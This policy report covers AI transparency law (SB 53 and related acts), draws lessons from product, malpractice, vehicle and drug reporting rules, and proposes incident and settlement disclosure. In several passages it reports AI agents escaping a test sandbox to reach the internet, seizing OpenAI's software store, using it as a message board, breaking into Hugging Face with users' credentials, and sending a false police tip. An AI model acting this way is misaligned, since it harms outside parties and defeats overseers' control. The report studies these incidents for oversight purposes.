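The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI's published framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage at that level, and claimed that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s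 claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so, but admitted it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. The group has a point, because a company that can reinterpret its own framework after the fact is not really bound by it. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

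Outsiders could make this complaint because they could compare two public documents, the framework and the system card. If OpenAI used a model only internally, it would not have to publish a system card, so outsiders could not make that comparison.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted more openly on the Hugging Face breach. He announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By mid-November he had sued the company, claiming that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, as CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade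 Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

Bonta's case partly supports the view that regulators can get what they need. He did not need a mandatory report to demand documents or to sue. But he served the subpoena ten weeks after OpenAI publicly disclosed the breach, and he could hardly have asked about an incident that nobody had disclosed.

SB 53 gives the attorney general, who alone can seek penalties under it, limited leverage. It sets no minimum safeguards, and mainly penalises large developers that break their own frameworks, mislead the public or fail to report. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. By comparison, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*. Arnold and Llerena argue that agencies need their own investigative powers to get details after a serious event. In *Trust but Verify*,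 a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### What employees can reveal

Regulators can also learn from employees about problems a developer has not reported. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who raise concerns, and from using contracts to silence them. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it.

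These protections are narrow in three ways. They cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents; lawmakers removed contractors, who were included in an earlier draft. The employee must reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken SB 53. The protections apply to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to a journalist. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the late changes that narrowed eligibility.

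An engineer who knew that a chatbot's suicide safeguards were failing would probably get no help from these provisions. California's general whistleblower law might protect the engineer, but it mainly covers reports of illegal conduct, and releasing a product with weak safeguards is not always illegal. Illinois has provisions similar to SB 53's. The amended RAISE Act has none, so employees in New York must rely on that state's general law. The ban on silencing contracts does not cover injured users. SB 53 would not stop a developer from asking a bereaved family to promise in a settlement not to contact a regulator, although a court might refuse to enforce the promise.

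### Who sees what

| Information | What regulators get | What the public gets | What neither gets automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident under state law | A short report | An anonymised annual summary | The logs and messages behind the report |
| Incident below the state threshold | What the developer volunteers, or what a subpoena produces | What the developer or a journalist reveals | Incidents that nobody reveals |
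| Serious incident under the EU AI Act | A report to the AI Office, within days for companies that follow the Code | What the Commission or the developer chooses to release | Incidents that the developer does not link to its model |
| Catastrophic-risk tests on a released model | The published summary, plus a redacted audit in Illinois from 2028 | The same | Redacted material and full test results |
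| Catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use | A periodic summary | Nothing | The full assessments, and risks the developer did not assess |
| Tests of self-harm safeguards | What the developer publishes, or what a subpoena produces | What the developer publishes | The rest of the results |
| Death linked to a chatbot in the US | The complaint, if the family sues | The same | Claims settled before anyone sues |
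| Confidential settlement | The terms, if an official knows to demand them | Usually only the fact that the case settled | The terms, and internal evidence from discovery |

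## How other industries make settlements and incidents visible to regulators

None of the AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union requires developers to report settlements. In the United States, malpractice insurers have had to report theirs since 1990, and makers of consumer products have had to report some of theirs since 1991. Separate rules require carmakers, device makers and drug companies to disclose incidents or test results. These rules have existed long enough to show what disclosure requirements achieve and how companies avoid them.

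### Three lawsuits in two years

Section 37 of the *Consumer Product Safety Act* requires a manufacturer to report a product model to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, once three lawsuits over it have ended in a settlement or a win for the plaintiff. Each suit must allege a death or a "grievous bodily injury", such as an amputation or a severe burn, and all three must end in the same two-year period. The manufacturer then has 30 days to report.

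The report names the manufacturer and the model, gives the type of injury, and states whether each case settled. It does not have to give the amount or, for a settled case, identify the lawsuit. CPSC staff compare the report with their own files and can ask for more information. *Confidentiality of reports* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) bars them from publishing the required information, though the leaders of two congressional committees can request it.

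Section 15 of the same act already required companies to report defects that could create a substantial hazard, but they can argue about what counts as substantial. Jonathan Judge, a lawyer who advises manufacturers, calls section 37 the backup in *Consumer Product Manufacturers* (2021), because a company can't argue in the same way about whether it has settled three such suits.

The test is objective, but it is easy to stay below the threshold. The two-year periods start on 1 January of each odd-numbered year, when the count returns to zero. A manufacturer that settles two suits in December 2024 and two more in January 2025 does not have to report, despite settling four in two months. One that settles two in every period could settle ten in a decade without reporting any. Each model is also counted separately, so three deaths from the same faulty part in three different models do not trigger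 section 37, although the Code of Federal Regulations notes that this pattern would strongly suggest a duty to report under section 15.

Consumer Reports investigated section 37 in 2021 and found that the CPSC rarely learns of these lawsuits. Over 25 years, only two companies were cited for failing to report them, according to FOX6's *Product safety warning system concerns* (2021). The high threshold and the resets explain this better than the length of lawsuits, which the investigation partly blamed. Lawsuits often last more than two years, but the law counts them by when they end, so a long suit delays a report without preventing one. The original bill would have required a report as soon as someone filed a single suit, and consumer advocates still want that. Judge told a reporter that the law is fine as it is, according to KSAT's *How early warnings about dangerous products may be missed*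 (2021).

Section 15 has not made up for the weakness of section 37. Public Citizen's *Consumers often left in the dark about dangerous products*, a review by a consumer advocacy group, found that manufacturers took an average of 2.7 years to report a hazard and the CPSC took another seven months to tell the public. More recently, Royal Sovereign pleaded guilty to wilfully failing to report on time that its air conditioners were catching fire. Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that the company knew about the problem from complaints and lawsuits. By 2016 the air conditioners had caused at least 42 fires, including one that killed a woman that year, but the recall came only in 2021. The company agreed to a civil penalty of $16.025 million, close to the legal maximum for a related series of violations.

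Even when the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) knows of a hazard, section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act generally stops it from publicly naming the product until the company has had a chance to object. A former head of NHTSA, the road safety regulator, said his agency could press for the recall of millions of Takata airbags because "we had the freedom to share what we knew", according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general.

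### The register of malpractice payments

The National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) has a much lower reporting threshold. An insurer or hospital that pays any amount to settle a malpractice claim against a named doctor or other practitioner must report the payment within 30 days. Hospitals, other healthcare organisations and state licensing boards can look up a practitioner by name. The public gets a data file with the names removed.

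That file shows how much a register of settlements can add to court records. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* (Bettis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) examined 15,196 reports about errors such as leaving an object inside a patient or operating on the wrong body part. Settlements accounted for 13,616 of them and court judgments for only 468, so anyone relying on judgments would have seen about 3% of the payments. However, the median report arrived three years after the error, and some took eight years or more.

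Hospitals and medical boards use the National Practitioner Data Bank. Public Citizen's *Request for Congressional Oversight of Department of Health and Human Services* (2019) cites the Data Bank's estimate that between 2008 and 2011 its reports contributed to more than 50,000 decisions a year to limit someone's practice. But 30 state medical boards made fewer than 100 searches each in 2017, at $2 a search.

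The main loophole is called the corporate shield. NPDB's *Q&A* confirms that nobody should report a payment made solely for a hospital or clinic. If a patient's lawyer agrees to drop the doctor from the suit and the hospital pays, the payment therefore doesn't appear on the doctor's record. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians* cites an estimate that the loophole hides about 20% of paid claims. Public Citizen petitioned the government in 2014 to close the loophole, and reports that the agency in charge refused. Doctors can also avoid a report by paying with their own money.

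The loophole also makes trends in the data hard to interpret. Reports of the surgical errors that Bettis and colleagues studied fell by about 4.1% a year from 2004 to 2025. Surgery may have become safer, or hospitals may have settled more claims in their own names as the share of doctors in private practice fell, from 60.1% in 2012 to 42.2% in 2024. Researchers cannot tell from the public file which explanation is right.

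Low thresholds make it harder to avoid reporting by paying just under the limit. In the Data Bank's early years, some states had their own registers that covered only payments above a certain amount, and malpractice payments in California were often one dollar below that state's limit.

The government has one of the worst reporting records. The Department of Health and Human Services runs the Data Bank, but Public Citizen calculated from the department's records that it failed to file 2,113 of the 3,352 reports it owed for its practitioners between 1994 and 2016. The department has argued that the law does not bind it, although its policy required the reports. In at least 344 of the unreported cases, its reviewers had concluded that the care was substandard.

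Evidence from the Data Bank also supports the objection that disclosure discourages settlement. *Impact of the National Practitioner Data Bank on Resolution of Malpractice Claims* (Waters, Studdert and colleagues) compared claims from before and after the Data Bank opened and found that doctors and their insurers had become less likely to settle. Other changes in malpractice law may have contributed. A report also stays on a named doctor's record permanently, which is a much stronger reason to fight a claim than a confidential notice about a product model would be.

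### Laws against secret settlements

Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990 bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard and makes private agreements that conceal one unenforceable, but it does not require any reporting. A public hazard can be a product, person, procedure or condition that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. Anyone substantially affected, including a news organisation, can challenge such an order or agreement. In the same year, Texas adopted a court rule that presumes court records are open and covers some unfiled settlements that affect public safety.

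These laws help a claimant who wants to speak out, but a journalist or regulator has to learn that an agreement exists before challenging it.

There is little good evidence on whether limits on secrecy reduce settlements. The federal court in South Carolina has refused to seal settlements since 2002. Joseph Anderson, the judge who promoted the rule, later told Congress that it had not led to more trials. His statement is some evidence against the prediction that companies would stop settling, but he was an advocate of the rule. It also covers only one district, where the parties could still keep an agreement secret by not filing it.

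### Early warnings from carmakers

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 after Firestone tires, mostly on Ford Explorers, broke apart in crashes that killed 271 people by NHTSA's count. The companies had kept quiet about the problem. The New York Times reported in 2001 that a group of injury lawyers had kept quiet too. They had noticed the pattern by 1996 but did not tell NHTSA for four years, because they feared an investigation that found no defect would damage their lawsuits.

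Large vehicle manufacturers must now send NHTSA a report every quarter. It lists each claim or notice alleging that a possible defect caused a death or injury, and gives totals for complaints, warranty claims and reports from the field. Manufacturers must list a claim even if they settle it early or secretly, because the claim itself triggers the duty to report. NHTSA publishes the entries on deaths and injuries but keeps the totals confidential.

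Manufacturers can still fail to report. Honda did not report 1,729 claims and notices of death or injury between 2003 and 2014. In 2015 it paid $70 million in penalties, half for those omissions and half for other reporting failures.

### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine and power steering then cut out, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

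One of the people killed was Brooke Melton, a nurse who died in Georgia in 2010. Her parents sued, and an engineer working for them compared switches from different model years. He found that General Motors had changed the switch without changing its part number, which had misled the company's investigators. In April 2013 the family's lawyer questioned the General Motors engineer responsible for the switch under oath. The company's outside lawyers warned that a jury might award heavy punitive damages, and the company settled confidentially in September. It began recalling the cars in February 2014.

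NHTSA already knew about some of the deaths. In 2007 one of its officials proposed investigating airbag failures in these cars, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports, but colleagues saw no clear trend. The agency also had a Wisconsin police report that linked an airbag failure to the ignition's position. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that staff had overlooked this evidence and that the agency did not check whether carmakers' early-warning data were complete. NHTSA had asked General Motors what caused some of the fatal crashes, but the company sometimes declined to answer, The New York Times reported in 2014.

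A bare notice of the Melton settlement, like the ones section 37 requires, would have changed little, because it would have added one more death to a pattern that NHTSA had already dismissed. NHTSA needed the engineer's explanation. If General Motors had been required to send NHTSA the evidence about the altered switch in April 2013, the recall could have started about nine months earlier, though still too late for Melton and many others.

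### Crashes of automated vehicles

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. For the most serious crashes, a company had to file a report if the system had been on within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash had a listed result, such as a death or an inflated airbag. This applied whether or not the system was at fault. The first report was due within a day until NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in 2025. The agency posts the reports online, but companies can ask it to withhold some details, including their descriptions of the crash.

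Teslas accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes in the first batch of data, which ran to May 2022. This does not show that Teslas were the most dangerous cars, because they transmit crash data automatically, while some other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. The figures also do not account for how far each company's cars had driven.

The order helped regulators punish an incomplete report. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty and paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report.

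### Device reports that only the regulator could read

Doctors can search a public database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for signs that a medical device is failing. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the agency. From the late 1990s, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of familiar problems instead of individual reports, so that its staff would not have to read thousands that were nearly identical. These alternative summary reports did not appear in the public database.

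In March 2019, Kaiser Health News found that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers in 2016, the summaries contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions that were not in the public database, which had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions.

Within months the FDA ended the programme and released the old reports, which covered 5.7 million incidents. In 2021 it tightened its rules for staplers used inside the body. The FDA had been receiving the reports all along, so the timing suggests that publicity did more than the reports to prompt action.

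### The missing antidepressant trials

Medicine also has the clearest measurement of how selective publication distorts evidence. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the FDA about its trials in advance and submit the results, good or bad. It could then choose which trials to publish in the medical journals that doctors read.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals published about them.

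| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of 51 published antidepressant trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA, which also had data on unpublished trials, considered 38 of 74 (51%) positive. On average, the drugs looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. All 12 drugs still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined the FDA's results, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit.

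Leading journals began to require advance registration of trials in 2005, and a 2007 law made sponsors of many drug and device trials register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. These sponsors generally have to post results there within a year of collecting the main data. In 2022, Turner and colleagues found that journals had accurately reported just under half of the unfavourable trials of four newer antidepressants, compared with three in 36 in their earlier study, and that exaggeration of the drugs' benefits had roughly halved.

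Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) found a larger change in big heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the trials published before 2000, when registration began, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two of 25 published afterwards. Registration makes it harder to switch to a more favorable measure after seeing the results, but the later trials may also have tested less promising treatments or compared them with better care.

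Many sponsors still post their results late or not at all. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law. Sponsors had reported results for 64% of the trials, including 41% that were reported on time. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for missing the deadline, but it had not yet fined anyone.

### Which features mattered

| Rule | What triggers a report | What the public can read |
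|---|---|---|
| Section 37 | Three serious suits over one model, settled or lost within a fixed two-year period | Nothing |
| National Practitioner Data Bank | Any payment for a named practitioner | Data without names |
| TREAD early warnings | A claim or notice of death or injury | Deaths and injuries, but not warranty data |
| Automated-vehicle crash order | A crash with a listed result soon after the system was on | Most details |
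| Alternative summary reports | A familiar type of device problem | Nothing until 2019 |
| Trial results law | A year passing after the main data are in | Results |

These rules differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of a single feature, but an objective reporting trigger helps only if companies cannot easily avoid it. Carmakers have to report a claim when it arrives, so settling it quietly does not avoid the report. A company can avoid reporting under section 37 by staying below the count that triggers it, and a hospital can avoid reporting a doctor to the Data Bank by paying in the doctor's place.

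The ignition switch and surgical stapler cases fit poorly with the hidden-record view, because in both the regulator had many of the relevant reports and did not act on them for years, a problem that more reports would not have solved. NHTSA needed the power to make General Motors explain a crash, and staff who could connect the reports it already had.

Penalties seem to matter mainly when someone checks for missing reports. Honda's omissions went unpunished for more than a decade, and most trial sponsors missed their deadlines while the FDA fined nobody. Checking requires a second set of records to compare with the reports. Turner and colleagues counted the unpublished trials using the FDA's records, and Public Citizen counted the department's missing reports using payment records it had obtained.

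Public access lets outsiders do some of this checking, and it puts pressure on a regulator that already has the information. It doesn't have to expose anyone's identity, since the Data Bank's public file and the pilots' reports NASA publishes both leave out names. Section 37 reports have no public version, so outsiders cannot tell whether there were only two citations in 25 years because nearly every manufacturer complied or because almost nobody checked.

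## Transparency requirements that would close the gap

Carmakers must report a claim of death or injury when they receive it, and drug companies must register a trial before they know its result. Similar duties for AI developers would give regulators much of the missing information, but settlements, incidents and test results each need a different rule. Lawmakers and companies are already debating broader incident reporting, independent testing and outside audits. Nobody in that debate seems to have proposed a register of settlements, a ban on clauses that stop claimants from talking to regulators, or case summaries that developers could cite.

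California is the most likely place for new rules. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September 2026, and the results came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main recommendations, including baseline state standards, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and more incident reporting. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills at an October hearing on SB 53 (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). Large business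 and tech groups opposed SB 53 in 2025 (KQED, *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*) and will probably resist some of the additions.

### Report settled injury claims

Any company that offers a chatbot to the public would have to tell a regulator within 30 days of agreeing to pay a claim over a death or an injury that needed hospital treatment. For lesser injuries, reporting would start with the fifth paid claim in any twelve months. A rolling count avoids the resets that weaken section 37, the three-lawsuit rule for consumer products. A payment by an insurer, a founder or a parent company would count as the company's own. The rule should depend on the number of users, not computing power, because Character Technologies may never have been a frontier developer.

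The form would state the product, the failure the claimant alleged, the type of injury and the claimant's age group. It would leave out names and give the settlement amount only as a broad range. It would also list the company's tests and incident records that the claimant's lawyers had obtained. In the hypothetical example of 20 lawsuits, five forms would have listed the same internal test, so the regulator would have known which test to ask for.

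The deadline for reporting a settlement should run from the agreement in principle. The Colorado families who settled with Character.AI were still waiting for a judge's approval almost seven months after the settlement was announced, so if the deadline ran from approval, no report would have been due in that time.

This would take companies little work. There are 22 known injury suits against Character.AI and OpenAI. Even if four in five claims settle before anyone sues, the two companies would file about 110 forms in total over several years.

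The burden on families could be greater. Doctors and their insurers became less willing to settle after the malpractice Data Bank opened, and AI developers might react the same way. The effect should be smaller for a confidential form about a product than for a permanent record about a named doctor, but some families could still wait longer for their money. Developers will also object that they sometimes pay weak claims to avoid legal fees. Regulators should therefore treat a single form as an allegation and look for the same failure in several forms.

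### Void clauses that keep people from regulators

A settlement could still keep the amount secret and stop a family from talking to reporters, but no court would enforce a promise not to talk to a regulator. The agreement would have to state this plainly, since people who sign a confidentiality clause may not know that part of it is void.

American law already has rules like this. The Securities and Exchange Commission bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. California goes further for sexual harassment. Once someone has filed a claim, a settlement generally cannot keep the facts secret, though it can keep the amount secret. Mello and Catalano proposed the same ban for malpractice settlements.

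Some families could receive less under this rule, because a developer may pay more for complete silence. That is a real loss, but the extra money pays for hiding a danger from the people whose job is to deal with it. The rule does not force a grieving family to speak to anyone.

Voiding the clause is not enough if the family has no documents left to share. Lawyers often have to return or destroy internal documents when a case ends, and a judge's protective order may forbid sharing them before then. The rule should let claimants' lawyers give a regulator any document that bears on safety, even if the settlement or protective order forbids it.

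### Report incidents before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena think developers should have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control over one, even if nobody is harmed. They would also base the duty to report on how much the government or the public could learn about risk from an event. An unexpected event would qualify, as would one that reveals advanced hacking or biological abilities or a failure of security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary.

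Their test has the right aim, but companies could argue about what counts as unexpected, much as they can argue about SB 53's terms now. Objective triggers would leave less to argue about. A developer would have to report if:

- an AI agent entered an outside system without the owner's permission
- an agent got internet access, or control over the developer's own systems, that its task was set up to deny
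- an agent altered or disabled the records used to monitor it
- anyone copied or changed a model's weights without authorisation.

OpenAI asked for a narrower change on 21 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that might get past an outside organisation's defences and expose its confidential data. The table applies that wording to known incidents, assuming developers would also have to report such behaviour.

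| Incident in 2026 | SB 53 now | OpenAI's wording | The four triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet during training, May | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Agents take control of OpenAI's own software store, by 5 July | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, July | No, according to Cal OES | Yes | Yes |
| Agents fill a German wiki with messages, from May | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if they were meant to be offline |
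| Agent opens non-public Medicare files, June | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Claude sends a false tip to a police website, July | No | No | Probably not |

OpenAI's wording would cover the attacks on other organisations but not the two warning signs inside the company. Even the four triggers probably don't cover the false police tip, because anyone may use a public form. The agency that receives the reports should be able to add triggers without waiting for a new law, which is one reason Arnold and Llerena want it to have rule-making power.

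On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed it, though he found it "a little funny" that the company now called itself a supporter of SB 53. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider interpreted it more cynically, as OpenAI advertising how good its models are at hacking and then taking credit for restraining them. California's November recommendations still list wider reporting as something to be done.

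In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes OpenAI as saying that its stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that requiring the same of everyone could create a "moat" around established developers. That objection applies mostly to monitoring and security requirements. Reporting costs far less, and lawmakers could limit the monitoring duty to large developers.

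Too many trivial reports would also be a problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company send a short notice first and the details after it has dealt with the emergency. A developer might have to give notice of an attack on an outsider within 72 hours, but could list contained incidents every three months.

### Register safety tests before running them

A developer that chooses which results to publish can make a model look safe without falsifying anything. Suppose a chatbot's self-harm safeguards have a 40% chance of passing any one version of a test, and the developer tries *k* versions. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one is a pass is

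1 − 0.6ᵏ

With five versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%, so the developer will almost always have a good result to put in the system card. A regulator who saw all five results would see three failures on average.

Under this requirement, the developer would register an evaluation before starting it. The entry would list the model, the risk, the method and the score that would cause concern. The developer would report the result within 90 days, even for models it never releases. The register would cover tests of self-harm safeguards, which SB 53's required summaries leave out.

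Researchers run thousands of small tests, and registering every one would waste their time. The duty to register could apply only to tests that inform a decision about releasing a model, using it internally or giving it more access. A developer could exploit that limit by labeling a test with unwelcome results "exploratory", so an auditor should compare the register with the evidence managers had when they decided.

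No current bill seems to include such a register. California's proposal for independent testing at all stages, including before release, comes closest. It would give the state the independent testers' results, but not necessarily the developer's own.

Making developers report bad results also gives them a reason to test less. A developer that is free to choose will run a test if

*V* > *c* + *qB*

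where *V* is the test's value to the developer, *c* is its cost, *q* is the chance of a bad result and *B* is the burden of having to report one. Take a test that costs $100,000, would catch problems worth $300,000 and has a 20% chance of a bad result. If reporting a bad result leads to penalties and delays worth $1.5 million, the expected burden is $300,000 and the developer skips the test. If the regulator punishes concealment but not the bad result itself, *B* might fall to $500,000. The expected burden is then $100,000, and the test is worth running.

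Leniency alone won't get companies to run the tests they most want to avoid. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for risk assessments. Citing evaluators such as METR, they also favour periodic reports, because deadlines tied to releases encourage companies to rush. A minimum set of tests would face resistance. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates". The regulator could reduce this resistance by specifying what to test, such as long conversations about self-harm, and letting developers choose the methods.

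Lawsuits complicate a reporting requirement, because a bad test result can also help claimants win against the developer. Lawmakers could bar lawyers from using the report as evidence while leaving the original test open to discovery. Families who sue would then keep the access to evidence they have now.

### Let an outsider see the unpublished record

All the duties described so far depend on companies reporting honestly. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to check that they do. Enforcement depends on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

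*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested, called third-party evaluation a key way to increase transparency. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly describes amendments that would have required third-party assessments, but the final law does not include that requirement.

The idea now has much more support. Newsom recently signed two bills that prepare for it. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes minimum standards for AI audits required by state law, so the bill will matter more once another law requires such audits. The November recommendations would make outside oversight mandatory. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI audits, urged Newsom to act on them at once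 or call a special session. Singer and colleagues also concluded in their November report for the Carnegie Endowment that California needs stronger evaluators. Several contributors to that report have since taken jobs with interested parties, including one at Cal OES and another at Anthropic.

Agreeing on audits is easier than making them rigorous. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require outside evaluators and set standards for them. A draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would let evaluators certify themselves, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

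To prevent this, the regulator should choose the auditor and pay it from a fee on all large developers. That would also remove the worry about future access that affected some of METR's judgment calls on the Hugging Face breach. The auditor should see incident tickets, settlement files and raw test records. It should also draw its own random sample to estimate how many incidents the developer never reported.

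Developers have reason to worry about leaks, because one auditor might visit several competitors. Illinois reduces this risk by letting developers restrict note-taking and require auditors to work on site, although tight limits on notes could also weaken the audit.

### Publish cases that later decisions can cite

SB 53's annual public summary will be aggregated, so readers may learn, for example, that there were six incidents without learning what went wrong in any of them. A transparency requirement could have the regulator publish a short account of each important case without naming people or, where possible, the company. Each account would describe the failure, what staff knew, what they decided and why the regulator agreed or disagreed.

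For example, a summary of the events at OpenAI in June and July 2026 might explain that agents had used a shared software store as a message board, that on-call staff saw no need to stop a test, and that agents had control of the store eight days later. An engineer at another developer could cite that summary as a reason to stop a similar test. A developer that continued testing in similar circumstances would have to record why its case was different. The summaries would work like persuasive precedent and make public the kind of reasoning that now guides decisions only inside a company.

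Arnold and Llerena support letting the government share incident information with the public and companies at risk. They argue that outside experts' analysis was invaluable after the Hugging Face breach. They do not propose summaries that developers must consider.

There are so few frontier developers that readers may guess which one a summary describes. To make that harder, the regulator could wait a year before publishing or combine similar cases. Where the facts are already in the news, there is little anonymity to protect. A developer might also complain that officials are making rules without a hearing. The developer should be able to publish a reply, and no summary should bind anyone.

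### A chatbot death and a breach

The table shows how all six requirements would have applied to two cases if they had been in force since the start of 2024 and had covered both Character Technologies and OpenAI. The cases are the death of Sewell Setzer, whose mother settled in January 2026, and the Hugging Face breach.

| Requirement | Settled chatbot death | Breach during an internal test |
|---|---|---|
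| Settlement reports | Regulator has the form by about 6 February 2026 | Nothing, since nobody was injured |
| No silencing clauses | The family and its lawyers can share evidence with regulators after settling | Hugging Face can talk to regulators even if it settles |
| Early incident reports | Nothing | Regulator gets one report by about 29 May 2026 and another by 8 July |
| Test register | Regulator has the results of any registered self-harm tests, possibly before the death | Regulator knows about the unreleased model and the hacking test before it starts |
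| Outside audit | Auditor can read staff messages and old tests | Auditor can ask why the test resumed on 7 July |
| Case summaries | Public and other developers can read what went wrong, probably in 2026 or 2027 | Same, probably in 2027 |

Setzer died in February 2024, and his mother's complaint became public that October, so the settlement form would have added only that the company had agreed to pay and which internal records her lawyers had seen. The form would help regulators much more in cases where families settled without suing. The test register would have had the best chance of preventing the death, but only if the company had tested long conversations with teenagers and someone had acted on the results. Nobody outside the company seems to know whether it ran such tests. The audit would also have preserved evidence, because a regulator's copy would survive the company's bankruptcy.

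In the breach, a 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to file its first report about six weeks before the attack, but that report might have changed nothing. OpenAI's own leaders did not understand what the message board meant, and the company did not yet know that its agents were using Hugging Face users' credentials, so the regulator could not have warned Hugging Face. The report due by 8 July, two days before the attack began, would have been more alarming because it would have shown that agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's systems and that the company had just restarted the tests.

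A regulator would have needed to understand that report immediately and have the power to act on it. The November recommendations would let California order an emergency shutdown. In an October letter to Newsom, Anthropic argued that a "kill switch" for whole models could falsely reassure officials. It preferred narrower measures, such as disabling a single agent, and said the government should be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*). In this case, a court would probably have been too slow, but disabling the agents might have worked if OpenAI had found them all.

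### Staff to read the reports

If an agency received 1,000 reports a year and spent a working day on each, it would need about five full-time analysts. Finding people who can interpret the logs is harder than paying them, because developers want to hire them too. Arnold and Llerena expect governments to rely partly on outside auditors. A fee on large developers could pay for the staff, and a public deadline for reviewing each serious report would expose any backlog.

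### Federal preemption

Congress could preempt much of this, replacing state law with federal law. According to Hashim, both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would preempt state frontier AI laws, including SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Both would leave child safety laws and some others in place. After criticism of the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said its preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

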